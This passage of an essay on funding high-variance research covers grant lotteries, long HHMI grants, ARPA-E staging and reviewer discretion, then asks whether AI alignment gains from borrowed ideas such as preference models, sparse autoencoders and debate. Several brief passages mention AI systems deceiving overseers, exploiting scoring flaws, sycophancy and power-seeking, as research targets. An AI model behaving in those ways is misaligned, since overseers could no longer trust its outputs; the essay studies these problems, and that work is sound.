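
| Correlation *r* | Pick from ten safe projects | Pick from ten risky projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 0.32 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.6 | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The risky projects are the better choice only if *r* is above about 0.32. This assumes that the signal is equally good for both kinds of project, but it may be worse for risky ones. If *r* were 0.5 for safe projects and 0.25 for risky ones, picking the apparent winner would add 1.54 points to each kind, and the safe projects would still be one point ahead.

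Variance is worth less when good work is recognized late. Highly novel papers tend to gather citations slowly at first, so a funder who judges projects by early citations could drop the ones that would have done best. Delay does less damage if the funder doesn't have to choose the best result because other researchers will eventually find it. But nobody benefits from the result until they do.

Few funders know what *r* is for their own reviewers, but they could get some idea of it from how well reviewers agree. If two groups of reviewers make independent errors, and each group's scores have a correlation of *r* with the true values, the correlation between the two sets of scores is *r*². If *r* is at the break-even point of 0.32, that correlation is only about 0.1. Agreement can be misleading, though, because two groups with the same prejudice will agree without being right.

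A trial compared a conventional panel with distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods selected different proposals, although both groups of reviewers prioritised originality. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* concludes from the same comparison that selection for funding is unstable and involves a lot of luck. The trial does not show which method chose better, but a funder whose decisions depend this much on the choice of reviewers should not assume that its *r* is high.

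### Long grants for people instead of projects

A funder with 100 projects can tolerate many failures, but a scientist may have only one or two projects under way when her grant comes up for renewal. Even if the funder would do best with the risky projects in the example, each scientist would do better on average with a safe one. Replacing the funder's review panel will not help if scientists never propose risky projects. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) opens with the difficulty that pioneers of mRNA-based drugs had in getting support. It discusses researchers, panel members and funding agencies separately because each may have its own reasons to avoid risk.

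The geneticist Mario Capecchi took such a risk in 1980, when he asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Had it failed, he later wrote, his NIH funding would have ended. It succeeded within four years, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, open with this story, then test whether a different kind of grant leads scientists to explore more. (The figures below are from the January 2011 revision, and the journal version appeared later that year.)

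Their hypothesis comes from a model by Gustavo Manso, in which the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure but rewards long-term success. The tolerance lets people try things that may not work, and the later reward discourages them from using that tolerance as an excuse to do nothing. Timely feedback also helps people waste less time on bad ideas.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder, comes close to this with its investigator programme. It appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change projects whenever they like. If it doesn't renew them, it funds them for two more years while they look for other money. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, lasts three to five years and supports a specified project. HHMI's decisions matched its stated policy. About 16% of investigators lost their appointment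 at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, and their achievements affected their chances only at the second.

The study compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who had to rely on other funders, especially the NIH. The researchers excluded 49 scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators in earlier hits, funding and other features, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

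On this comparison, HHMI appointment increased the number of papers by 39%, the number in the top 5% by citations by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by about 96%, so the share of an investigator's papers that reached the top 1% rose by about 40%. Investigators also took up newer topics, and the subject terms of their papers overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier work. The two groups had similar output for the first three years and diverged only after four or five years, so an evaluation at three years would have found no benefit.

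The researchers also counted flops, meaning papers that ranked lower by citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. HHMI investigators had 35% more of them, which the researchers interpret as a sign of riskier work. But the investigators also published more papers, so they had more chances to fail as well as to succeed. If output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different statistical comparisons, but it leaves little evidence that any one paper was more likely to fail. HHMI investigators also had more papers in the bottom quarter by citations, but those estimates were too imprecise to be informative.

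It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the terms of the grant. HHMI chooses people who have already had a major success, and its judges may be good at spotting those about to have another. Comparing changes over time controls for fixed differences between scientists but not for the judges' foresight. HHMI investigators also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Azoulay and colleagues argue that prestige probably explains little, because another study found that appointment only slightly increased citations to investigators' earlier papers. They are less sure how easily, and at what cost, anyone could expand the programme. The blog Nintil raises the same doubt and suggests the effect may be too large to be true.

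Long grants have not always encouraged risk. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022), an earlier version of their ERC study, found no significant increase in novelty among established researchers who won the ERC's long and generous grants. The gap in risk-taking between winners and losers appeared only among early-career applicants. One possible reason for the difference from HHMI is that ERC panels choose among proposals, so winners may already have a project planned. The studies also measured different things, and neither separated the effect of a grant's length from the effects of the freedom, feedback and money that came with it.

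### Stopping failures and extending successes

Paying for a project in stages can make a gamble worthwhile even if its average return doesn't cover its full cost. Suppose a project costs 2 in its first stage and 8 in its second, and has a 10% chance of producing something worth 60 and otherwise produces nothing. A funder who commits to both stages spends 10 for an average return of 6. If a review after the first stage shows which projects will succeed, the funder spends 2 on every project and another 8 on one in ten, an average of 2.8 per project for the same average return.

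A poor review can eliminate this gain. If reviewers continue only half of the projects that would have succeeded and a tenth of those that would have failed, the average return falls to 3, below the average cost of 3.1.

The best-documented example of staged funding is the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US Department of Energy modelled on the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. Its programme directors are technical experts on short appointments who meet each research team at least quarterly. They rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it may not recover. They can then change the project's goals, budget or length, or end it.

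*An Assessment of ARPA-E* (National Academies, 2017) found that directors used these powers often but rarely stopped a project. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained $0.2 million and half a year. Only 25 of 440 completed projects ended early. If each had an average budget and stopped halfway, the agency saved about 3% of its spending on projects, much less than in the example.

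Stopping more projects might not have helped. A project rated red in one quarter had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next, so a rule that ended every red project immediately would have stopped some that could recover. Leaving the decision to directors avoided this, although it may also have let them continue weak projects.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020) report in *Know when to fold ’em* that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. A funder who wants exceptional results also needs to put more money into projects that are going unexpectedly well. Projects that staff had shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than others that ended up about the same size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make a risky portfolio more productive. But the cuts themselves could have reduced the results, and the comparison can't separate that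 effect from staff correctly judging which projects were failing.

Other evidence on ARPA-E's results is promising but limited. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* describes a study in which start-ups patented at twice the rate after their award, even after adjustment for other influences on patenting. But patents are an early sign of progress, and new companies still have to raise money to build and sell a product.

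Staged funding conflicts to some extent with the approach that seems to have worked at HHMI. In Manso's model, a funder encourages more exploration if it can commit not to drop people after a poor start, even when dropping them would then be efficient. A scientist who expects a strict review after a year will choose something that shows results within a year. Staging therefore works better when early tests are informative. A battery project has probably failed if the battery stores far less energy than planned, but a biologist's move into a new subject may not have failed just because it has produced few publications after two years.

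Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues recommend the ARPA model in similar circumstances, for research with a definite mission on young technologies that have much room to improve, where the existing innovation system is inefficient. *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, an essay about ARPA-E in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that offices responsible for deployment, standards or policy should not take large risks, because they need to be confident that what they introduce is ready for use.

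### Lotteries

Most grant lotteries are partial, meaning that reviewers first decide which proposals are good enough and the funder then draws the winners at random from those. A random draw does not by itself favour variance, since the winners will on average have the same mix of safe and risky projects as the pool. The funder also gives up whatever information reviewers have about which of the passing proposals are better, though this matters little if reviewers can't rank them reliably.

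A lottery can help novel proposals that reviewers consider good enough to fund but would rank below the others. It can't help those that reviewers reject before the draw. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are novel, and reviewers pass 8 of those and 48 of the 80 conventional ones. If awards are then drawn at random from the 56 that passed, novel proposals will win about one in seven, although they made up one in five applications.

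The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its small grants since 2022. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70% and around 60% of applicants passed the quality threshold in each round. Before the change, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made 13% of applications and won 11% of awards; afterwards, they made 19% and won 17%. Their share of awards was close to their share of applications in both periods, so most of the increase came from who applied rather than how the Academy chose among them. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…?*, also found a disproportionate rise in Asian and British Asian applicants.

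The trial also aimed to reduce the work of assessing proposals, and the director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, says it has. The published figures don't show by how much, and assessors now have far more proposals to check against the threshold. The Academy's chief executive says in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants also seem to accept the decisions more readily.

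The Academy has so far tested its lottery for fairness, workload and acceptance, but not whether it leads to better research. It has extended the trial to 2028, partly to allow time to study the research itself. A smaller British trial used a partial lottery to distribute money for improving research culture. In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram (2025) studied the views of the people involved, some of whom worried about fairness and quality.

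New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a partial lottery since 2013, which allowed researchers to measure the effect of winning a grant. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations, but neither difference was clear. The 95% interval for papers ran from 33% fewer to 39% more, so the trial could not rule out an effect as large as the one estimated for HHMI. Because the trial compared winners with losers, it did not test whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel does.

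Funders could also use random selection to test whether a scheme produces more exceptional results, but only on a much larger scale. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial would need about 6,300 papers in each group to detect a rise in the hit rate from 1% to 1.56%. Few funders could run a trial that large alone. A looser definition of a hit, such as the top 10%, would require fewer papers but would be less informative about breakthroughs.

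### Awards that one reviewer can secure

Panels that average their scores favour proposals that nobody dislikes. If three reviewers give one proposal scores of 5, 2 and 2 and another 4, 4 and 3, the second wins, although only the first has a reviewer who thinks it outstanding. A "golden ticket" or "wildcard" lets a reviewer overrule the average. Feliciani describes it in *Wildcard in the review panel* (a catalogue entry last updated in March 2026) as an option for each reviewer to choose one proposal per funding call for direct funding.

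Denmark's Villum Foundation tried golden tickets in 2017, along with anonymous applications. Science|Business reports that a sizeable proportion of the successful proposals would not have won under a consensus-based system, but it gives no evidence on how the research turned out. The US National Science Foundation has since started its own pilot with the Institute for Progress, a think tank. According to rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, the agency is running the pilot privately and may not publish the results.

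ARPA-E provides more evidence on outcomes, because outside experts score its proposals but one programme director decides which to recommend. The agency's head nearly always agrees. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, most of which had two to four reviews. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had simply ranked proposals by average score.

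The directors seem to have looked for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. A proposal whose highest score was one point higher, on a five-point scale, was about 16 percentage points more likely to be selected. Once the researchers accounted for the highest score, the lowest score made no clear difference. Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative". In interviews, some directors said they deliberately chose a mix of technical approaches, which should make the projects' successes and failures more independent of one another.

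By most short-term measures, the projects with low average scores did about as well as the others. Overall, 45% of projects led to a publication, 42% to a patent application, and 32% to some form of commercial progress, such as private investment. But the estimates of the difference between the two groups are imprecise. The publication rate for high-scoring projects could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 percentage points higher than the rate for low-scoring ones to 9 points lower.

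Projects that at least one reviewer had scored very low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Perhaps those reviewers had noticed real problems. However, this was one of 15 comparisons, and one or two of those could easily look significant by chance.

The study could not follow the high-scoring proposals that directors had turned down, so it does not establish whether the directors chose better than a ranking would have. It also mostly recorded whether a project had produced anything, which is a poor test of a strategy that aims for a few very large successes. The National Academies suggested that projects chosen at a director's discretion might eventually have the same average results as the others but more big successes and more complete failures. A funder that pays for variance wants this pattern, but the oldest projects had started only about six years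 before the study ended, too recently to tell whether it had appeared.

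## Should AI alignment expect breakthroughs from other fields?

AI alignment should expect some useful ideas from other fields, but probably not from most of the outsiders who try. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One of its standard training methods relies on a statistical model from 1952. A later idea from neuroscience became a leading way to study the inside of language models, but simpler methods then outperformed it in practical tests. Ideas from theoretical computer science, geometry and physics remain largely untested on the most capable systems. Funders are paying for more attempts to borrow from other fields, mostly through programmes too recent to have results.

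### Choosing between two answers

Developers often want an AI system to do things that people can recognise but not define, such as giving a helpful answer. People also struggle to score such things consistently, though they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that turns choices like these into scores:

probability of preferring A to B = exp(*a*) ÷ (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

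Here *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and other machine-learning researchers used the model to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to assign scores that explained their choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to earn high scores. The researchers barely had to change the formula. It was harder to train the network with as few comparisons as people could supply, and to collect new ones as the robot's behaviour changed.

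Researchers later applied the same approach to language models, and it is now part of the field's core. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 influential alignment papers, starting from four highly cited ones. One was Christiano's, and the other three deal with training language models on preferences. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites two published training efforts, one that used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and another that used more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

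A known weakness of the method is that it teaches a system what people approve of. *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for research from the large funder Open Philanthropy, warns that sufficiently capable systems could exploit flaws in the scoring or deceive their overseers.

### Sparse coding, a disappointing import

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Each number helps represent many things, so reading them one at a time reveals little. Neuroscientists worked on a similar problem in vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field assumed that each natural image combines a few features from a large dictionary, and had a computer learn the dictionary from photographs. The learned features resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

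In 2023, machine-learning researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham applied the idea to language models. They trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time:

loss = reconstruction error + *λ* × (sum of the features' strengths)

The second term discourages the network from using many features, but it also makes the network underestimate the features that it is right to use. For example, if a feature needs a strength of 5 for a perfect reconstruction, the error is (5 − *f*)², and *λ* is 2, then the loss is lowest when *f* is 4. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this problem by separating the choice of features from the estimate of their strength (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*). The imported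 method needed several such improvements, and a lot of computing power, before anyone could use it on large models.

The method then did poorly on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders, partly because of this result. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on many data sets and also found that simple methods did as well or better. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe repeatedly getting promising results that disappeared when they compared sparse autoencoders with a strong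 enough alternative.

Bias against the method is an unlikely explanation, because some of these researchers had helped develop it and the second group says it wanted sparse autoencoders to win. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more basic problem. It tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, but nobody knows their true features, so this check is only possible with artificial data.

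Sparse autoencoders have had some success. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists earlier studies in which they helped remove bias from a classifier and find undesirable features in a model of human preferences. But each study looked closely at a single example, and some compared the method with weaker alternatives than others did.

### Proofs, geometry and physics

In an interactive proof, somebody with little computing power questions a powerful but untrustworthy expert and can check answers they could never have worked out. Theoretical computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a version for AI called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. For example, one system might present a 1,000-step calculation and the other might say it contains a mistake. If the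 critic can keep pointing to the half with the mistake, ten rounds isolate a single step, which the judge can check.

This fails if a dishonest debater presents a long argument whose conclusion is wrong but whose error neither system can find. *Alignment*, a list of research by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a June 2025 proposal for avoiding this problem, called prover-estimator debate. The proposal is a theoretical result, and much of the machine-learning work of training strong debaters and testing whether judges reach the right answer remains to be done. UK AISI says that many of the questions in its alignment agenda concern debate and related ways of supervising capable systems, and Open Philanthropy asked for more tests of debate in its 2025 call.

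Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry. Classical statistics mostly assumes that different parameter settings make a model behave differently, but in a neural network many settings produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model predicts *a* × *b* × *x* and the correct prediction is always zero. The model is perfect whenever *a* or *b* is zero, so its best settings form a cross instead of a single point. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed how to measure a model's effective complexity in such cases. The classical value for two parameters is 1, but his measure gives ½ for this model.

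Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, helped bring the theory into alignment research. He and others hope that changes in effective complexity will reveal when a network reorganises itself during training, perhaps in a way that affects its later behaviour. Nobody can calculate effective complexity exactly for a large network, so researchers developed ways to estimate it by sampling, and they have mostly demonstrated these methods on small models. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains the broader appeal by noting that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a new setting.

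Computational mechanics, a branch of physics, studies what a predictor has to remember about the past. In 2024, Adam Shai, whose background is in neuroscience, worked with the physicist Paul Riechers and others to train small language models on sequences from simple processes with hidden states. The theory predicts a particular geometric arrangement of beliefs about those states, and the researchers found it in the models' activations. The confirmation was striking, but developers cannot yet use it to determine whether a large model is safe.

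People who already worked in computer science or machine learning brought in the first three ideas, including the only one routinely used for training, and outsiders brought in the last two. This fits the evidence that researchers tend to do worse when they move far from their earlier work, but five hand-picked cases prove little, and the outsiders' ideas are also more recent.

### Failures that nobody remembers

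Any list of ideas known to have been borrowed from other fields overstates how often such borrowing succeeds, because people rarely record an idea that never caught on. Sparse autoencoders are on the list only because they did well enough for several teams to test them thoroughly. If researchers had tried 50 ideas from neuroscience and abandoned 48 after a few months, the list could look much the same.

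A better record would start before anyone knew the results. Shallow Review, a survey of alignment research, lists current agendas and their papers. One agenda, with seven papers, uses category theory, a branch of mathematics, to describe an AI system's goals regardless of the hardware it runs on. Another, with four, draws on complexity theory, game theory and learning theory to prove that a safety process would work if it had enough resources. Someone who checked the whole list again in ten years could estimate what share of the agendas had failed, although the estimate would still omit ideas that people dropped before writing anything.

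### How isolated is AI safety research?

AI safety, a broader field that includes alignment, has grown quickly since about 2015, according to both *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). Several studies have used publication records to examine the connections of AI safety or of AI research in general.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses more on present harms such as social bias. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers contained keywords from both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were between people in the same community. More than 85% of the connections between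 the two communities came from 5% of papers, so the communities could become more separate if a few people left.

The two communities look less separate in their individual figures than in the overall figure of 83.1%. Among co-authorships involving a safety author, 73.5% were with other safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher because a co-authorship between the two communities lowers both of these percentages but counts only once in the total. Even so, authors co-authored within their own community much more often than chance would produce.

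This study measured co-authorship, but a safety researcher can read and cite ethics papers without working with their authors. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) measured citations instead, but in language, machine learning and computer vision research rather than safety. Each community cited its own work 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would if authors chose papers at random, and cited the others less often than chance. Some of this is inevitable, since most of what a vision researcher needs is in vision papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by big technology companies were more insular than others, which matters for alignment because much alignment work takes place at AI companies.

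Isolation could mean that researchers haven't yet noticed useful ideas from other fields, or that they have looked and found little they could use. To tell which, a study would have to compare the outcomes of safety papers that drew on distant fields with those of other safety papers, and none of these studies did that.

### Do findings from journals apply to preprints and forum posts?

The large citation studies would be hard to repeat for alignment because most of them use journals to represent areas of knowledge. AI researchers publish mainly at a few large conferences that each cover nearly all of AI. A paper that combines two distant ideas from the same conference would therefore look conventional, and a routine paper that cites one psychology journal could look atypical. Preprints make this worse if a database treats their server as a single journal.

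Databases also miss important work. Scopus, a standard citation database, lacked three of the ten leading AI conferences chosen for the study of corporate funding, so the study had to use substitutes. One of the three was NeurIPS, among the most important in the field. Forum posts are even less likely to appear. Google DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders as a forum post because the team did not think they would make a good paper. An analysis of journals would therefore have missed one of the most informative results about a method imported into alignment. However, posts like this also reveal some failures that would stay hidden in other fields.

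Recognition may come faster too. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of one leading conference from 2017 to 2025, points out that preprints circulate ideas well before conference deadlines. Groups that might have made the same discovery independently in a journal-based field instead read and cite each other. The study also estimates that those nine years contained three to five generations of research topics, each lasting roughly two to three years. If an unusual paper took four years to gain recognition, as the most novel ones did in the 2001 sample, its topic might be out of date by then.

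Some evidence suggests that AI researchers notice novelty immediately. *Paper Espresso* (Du and Huang, 2026) tracked more than 13,300 popular AI preprints over 35 months and found that those with the most novel topics received twice the median number of upvotes. But an upvote takes little effort and does not mean that anyone will use the paper. The sample also contained only preprints that were already popular, and a novel topic need not involve an unusual combination. Novel work may well have more variable results in alignment, as it does in general, but the hit rates and delays measured in journals are poor estimates for alignment.

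### Reasons to expect more, and to expect less

In a mature field, researchers have already tried many of the obvious combinations, so an untried one is more likely to be useless. Alignment researchers have had much less time to try them. In 2020, Juric and colleagues described most of the field's technical questions as open. In 2025, Open Philanthropy was far from confident that any existing technique would keep working on systems well beyond human ability, and called for more fundamental research. If no established method is good enough, a newcomer's idea can more easily improve on the existing ones.

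Outsiders may also already have the right tools. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* proposes treating AI systems as strategic agents and designing incentives that lead them to behave well, as economists have long tried to do for people and companies. The Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund, hopes complexity theory will supply precise concepts for AI security, as entropy did for information theory. These analogies are plausible, as was the one between language models and the visual cortex, but that doesn't guarantee the tools will work for alignment.

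The same immaturity makes it difficult to tell which ideas from other fields work. Sparse autoencoders could be clearly tested against simpler methods, and the simpler methods did better. But nobody can yet test whether a method will align a system more capable than any that exists, and that is the test that matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment involves many "fuzzy" tasks whose results people find hard to check. Funders gain little from a wide spread of results if they cannot recognise the best project.

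Every imported idea described above also needed people who could train and test neural networks. A neuroscientist who enters alignment has to learn these skills or find a partner who has them, and researchers who move far from their previous work are less likely than usual to write a hit paper. A breakthrough from another field seems most likely when an outsider brings an idea that researchers can test on today's models, and works with someone who knows how to test it.

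### What the funders pay for

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* states that it deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community underrates. This was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, although a separate British programme, Safeguarded AI, had £59 million. (Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.)

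UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and, with its partners, funded 60 projects in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory might shape its behaviour. In another, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make them easier to predict.

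The rules only partly favour unusual ideas. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and a team that is likely to deliver. Innovation means going beyond incremental improvements, and the guidance encourages work across disciplines. But a proposal also needs a realistic plan with clear, tangible outputs, and the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. Most applicants were rejected at the first stage, where about one in eight got through, compared with about six in ten at the second. The original timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the shortlist. Reviewers working that quickly could easily overlook an unfamiliar idea, though the project fell behind its timetable and this stage may also have taken longer.

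Shortlisted applicants were each due to spend four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor, which could give an outsider the machine-learning advice that a first attempt would lack.

The grants date from February 2026, so it is too early for results. It is unclear how much money remains. The February announcement gave the fund's total as £27 million and promised another round that summer. UK AISI's later page, *The Alignment Project*, says the first round awarded more than £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project, and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

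Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) expected to spend about $40 million over five months through its 2025 call for proposals, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and needed no background in safety research. The call listed 21 research areas, marking some as favourites and others, including "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", as facing a high bar. The funder admits that its list leans toward areas its evaluators know. That may be sensible, since they can judge those areas better, but it means that the most unusual proposals had to be better than the rest to win. The funder also sought alternatives to sparse autoencoders for finding features inside models, so it was trying to reduce the field's reliance on one popular method borrowed from another field.

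The PIBBSS fellowship recruits researchers from fields such as ecology, linguistics, physics and philosophy, most of whom have a doctorate or are working toward one. According to PIBBSS (2026), its next cohort of about 20 will spend three months in Cape Town with a stipend of $3,000 a month, plus flights, accommodation and meals on workdays. Applicants don't need a project. Over several interviews, the organisers help them develop one and match them with a mentor. The fellowship addresses the difficulty of entering a field alone, and at $9,000 per stipend it is a cheap way to find out whether someone's expertise is useful.

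The fellowship says that more than 73 alumni have gone on to work in government, AI companies, universities and independent research. But people who win a competitive fellowship might have found such jobs anyway, and career outcomes don't measure whether the fellowship produces breakthroughs. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the alumni's ideas other researchers took up, and preferably the same figure for applicants who narrowly missed out.

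AE Studio, a software consultancy, runs its own alignment research and aims for variance. It argues that the field's talent and money are concentrated on a few agendas, so it backs many neglected ones, each with a small chance of success. If each project had an independent 2% chance, 10 projects would give an 18% chance of at least one success and 50 would give 64%. As with other funding for variance, the projects have to be independent and somebody has to recognise the successes. Running 50 projects also takes a lot of people, and Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 people work on the programme and lists three papers.

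One of those papers, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), borrows from research on empathy. AE Studio cites evidence that people are more helpful when their brains represent themselves and others in similar ways. The researchers gave a language model pairs of sentences, one about itself and one about somebody else, and trained it to make its internal representations of the two more alike. Doing this with three models and five random seeds took only about 65 minutes in total. Afterwards, the models were much less likely to give deceptive answers in a short written scenario. This is encouraging, but they may still deceive people in other kinds of scenarios.

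### Will the ideas arrive in time?

A good idea is less useful for alignment if it matures after the systems it was meant for have been built. In its call, Open Philanthropy says that many AI researchers and developers expect human-level AI within a decade. HHMI's long grants took four or five years to show a benefit, and highly novel papers are also slow to gain recognition.

Suppose a familiar method will take two years to become usable and one borrowed from another field will take six. If the familiar method has a 90% chance of being ready in time and the borrowed one has a 50% chance, the borrowed one must be more than 1.8 times as valuable to be the better choice. A funder who expects rapid AI progress should therefore expect more value from ideas from distant fields before choosing them, or choose ones that someone can test within months.

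This does not rule out slow research, because methods for today's systems may stop working on more capable ones. Open Philanthropy funds work on both near-human and superhuman systems for this reason. Some of the usual delay is also avoidable. Researchers in other fields have to come across a novel biology paper on their own, whereas a fellowship with mentors introduces them to the idea directly. The field can also sometimes evaluate a borrowed method quickly, since negative results on sparse autoencoders appeared within about two years of the method's first successes.

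### Projects that do harm

Some alignment projects could do harm, either by making AI systems more capable before anyone can control them or by persuading developers that an unsafe system is safe. The usual argument for high-variance research doesn't account for this, because it assumes that failed projects are merely useless. A programme's best project can make up for many useless ones, but it can't undo the damage from harmful ones.

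Suppose each project has a 10% chance of solving a problem, and a solution is worth 50 units no matter how many projects find one. Each project also has a 10% chance of causing 20 units of harm, and these harms add up.

| Projects | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 20 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 43.9 | 40 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 47.9 | 60 | −12.1 |

With no risk of harm, more projects would always help, apart from their cost. Here the programme should stop at nine or ten.

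The risk is hard to avoid because the same work can improve both safety and performance. Training on human preferences made language models better at following instructions and much more useful as products. Silverstein and Ganguli's project will examine whether a change to the design of AI models can speed up training, improve performance, and make the results more predictable.

AE Studio regards this overlap as an advantage. It argues that alignment will survive later rounds of improvement only if it also makes a model more capable, since developers will otherwise remove it. The argument has some merit, because a company under commercial pressure is more likely to adopt a method that doesn't put it at a disadvantage. But it also gives researchers a reason to prefer projects that speed up AI progress, and a project that improves performance but not safety only makes the system more capable.

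Citation counts can't identify harmful research, because a paper that speeds up dangerous capabilities may be highly cited. A funder could ask reviewers to judge a proposal's potential harm separately from its promise. One enthusiastic reviewer could then rescue an unusual proposal, unless it was judged dangerous.

### Can automated researchers try more combinations?

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and power-seeking. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read a survey of the literature, proposed a way to train a small language model, ran the training for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared their scores. The researchers rejected methods that significantly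 damaged the model's general abilities.

The leading method improved the model on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

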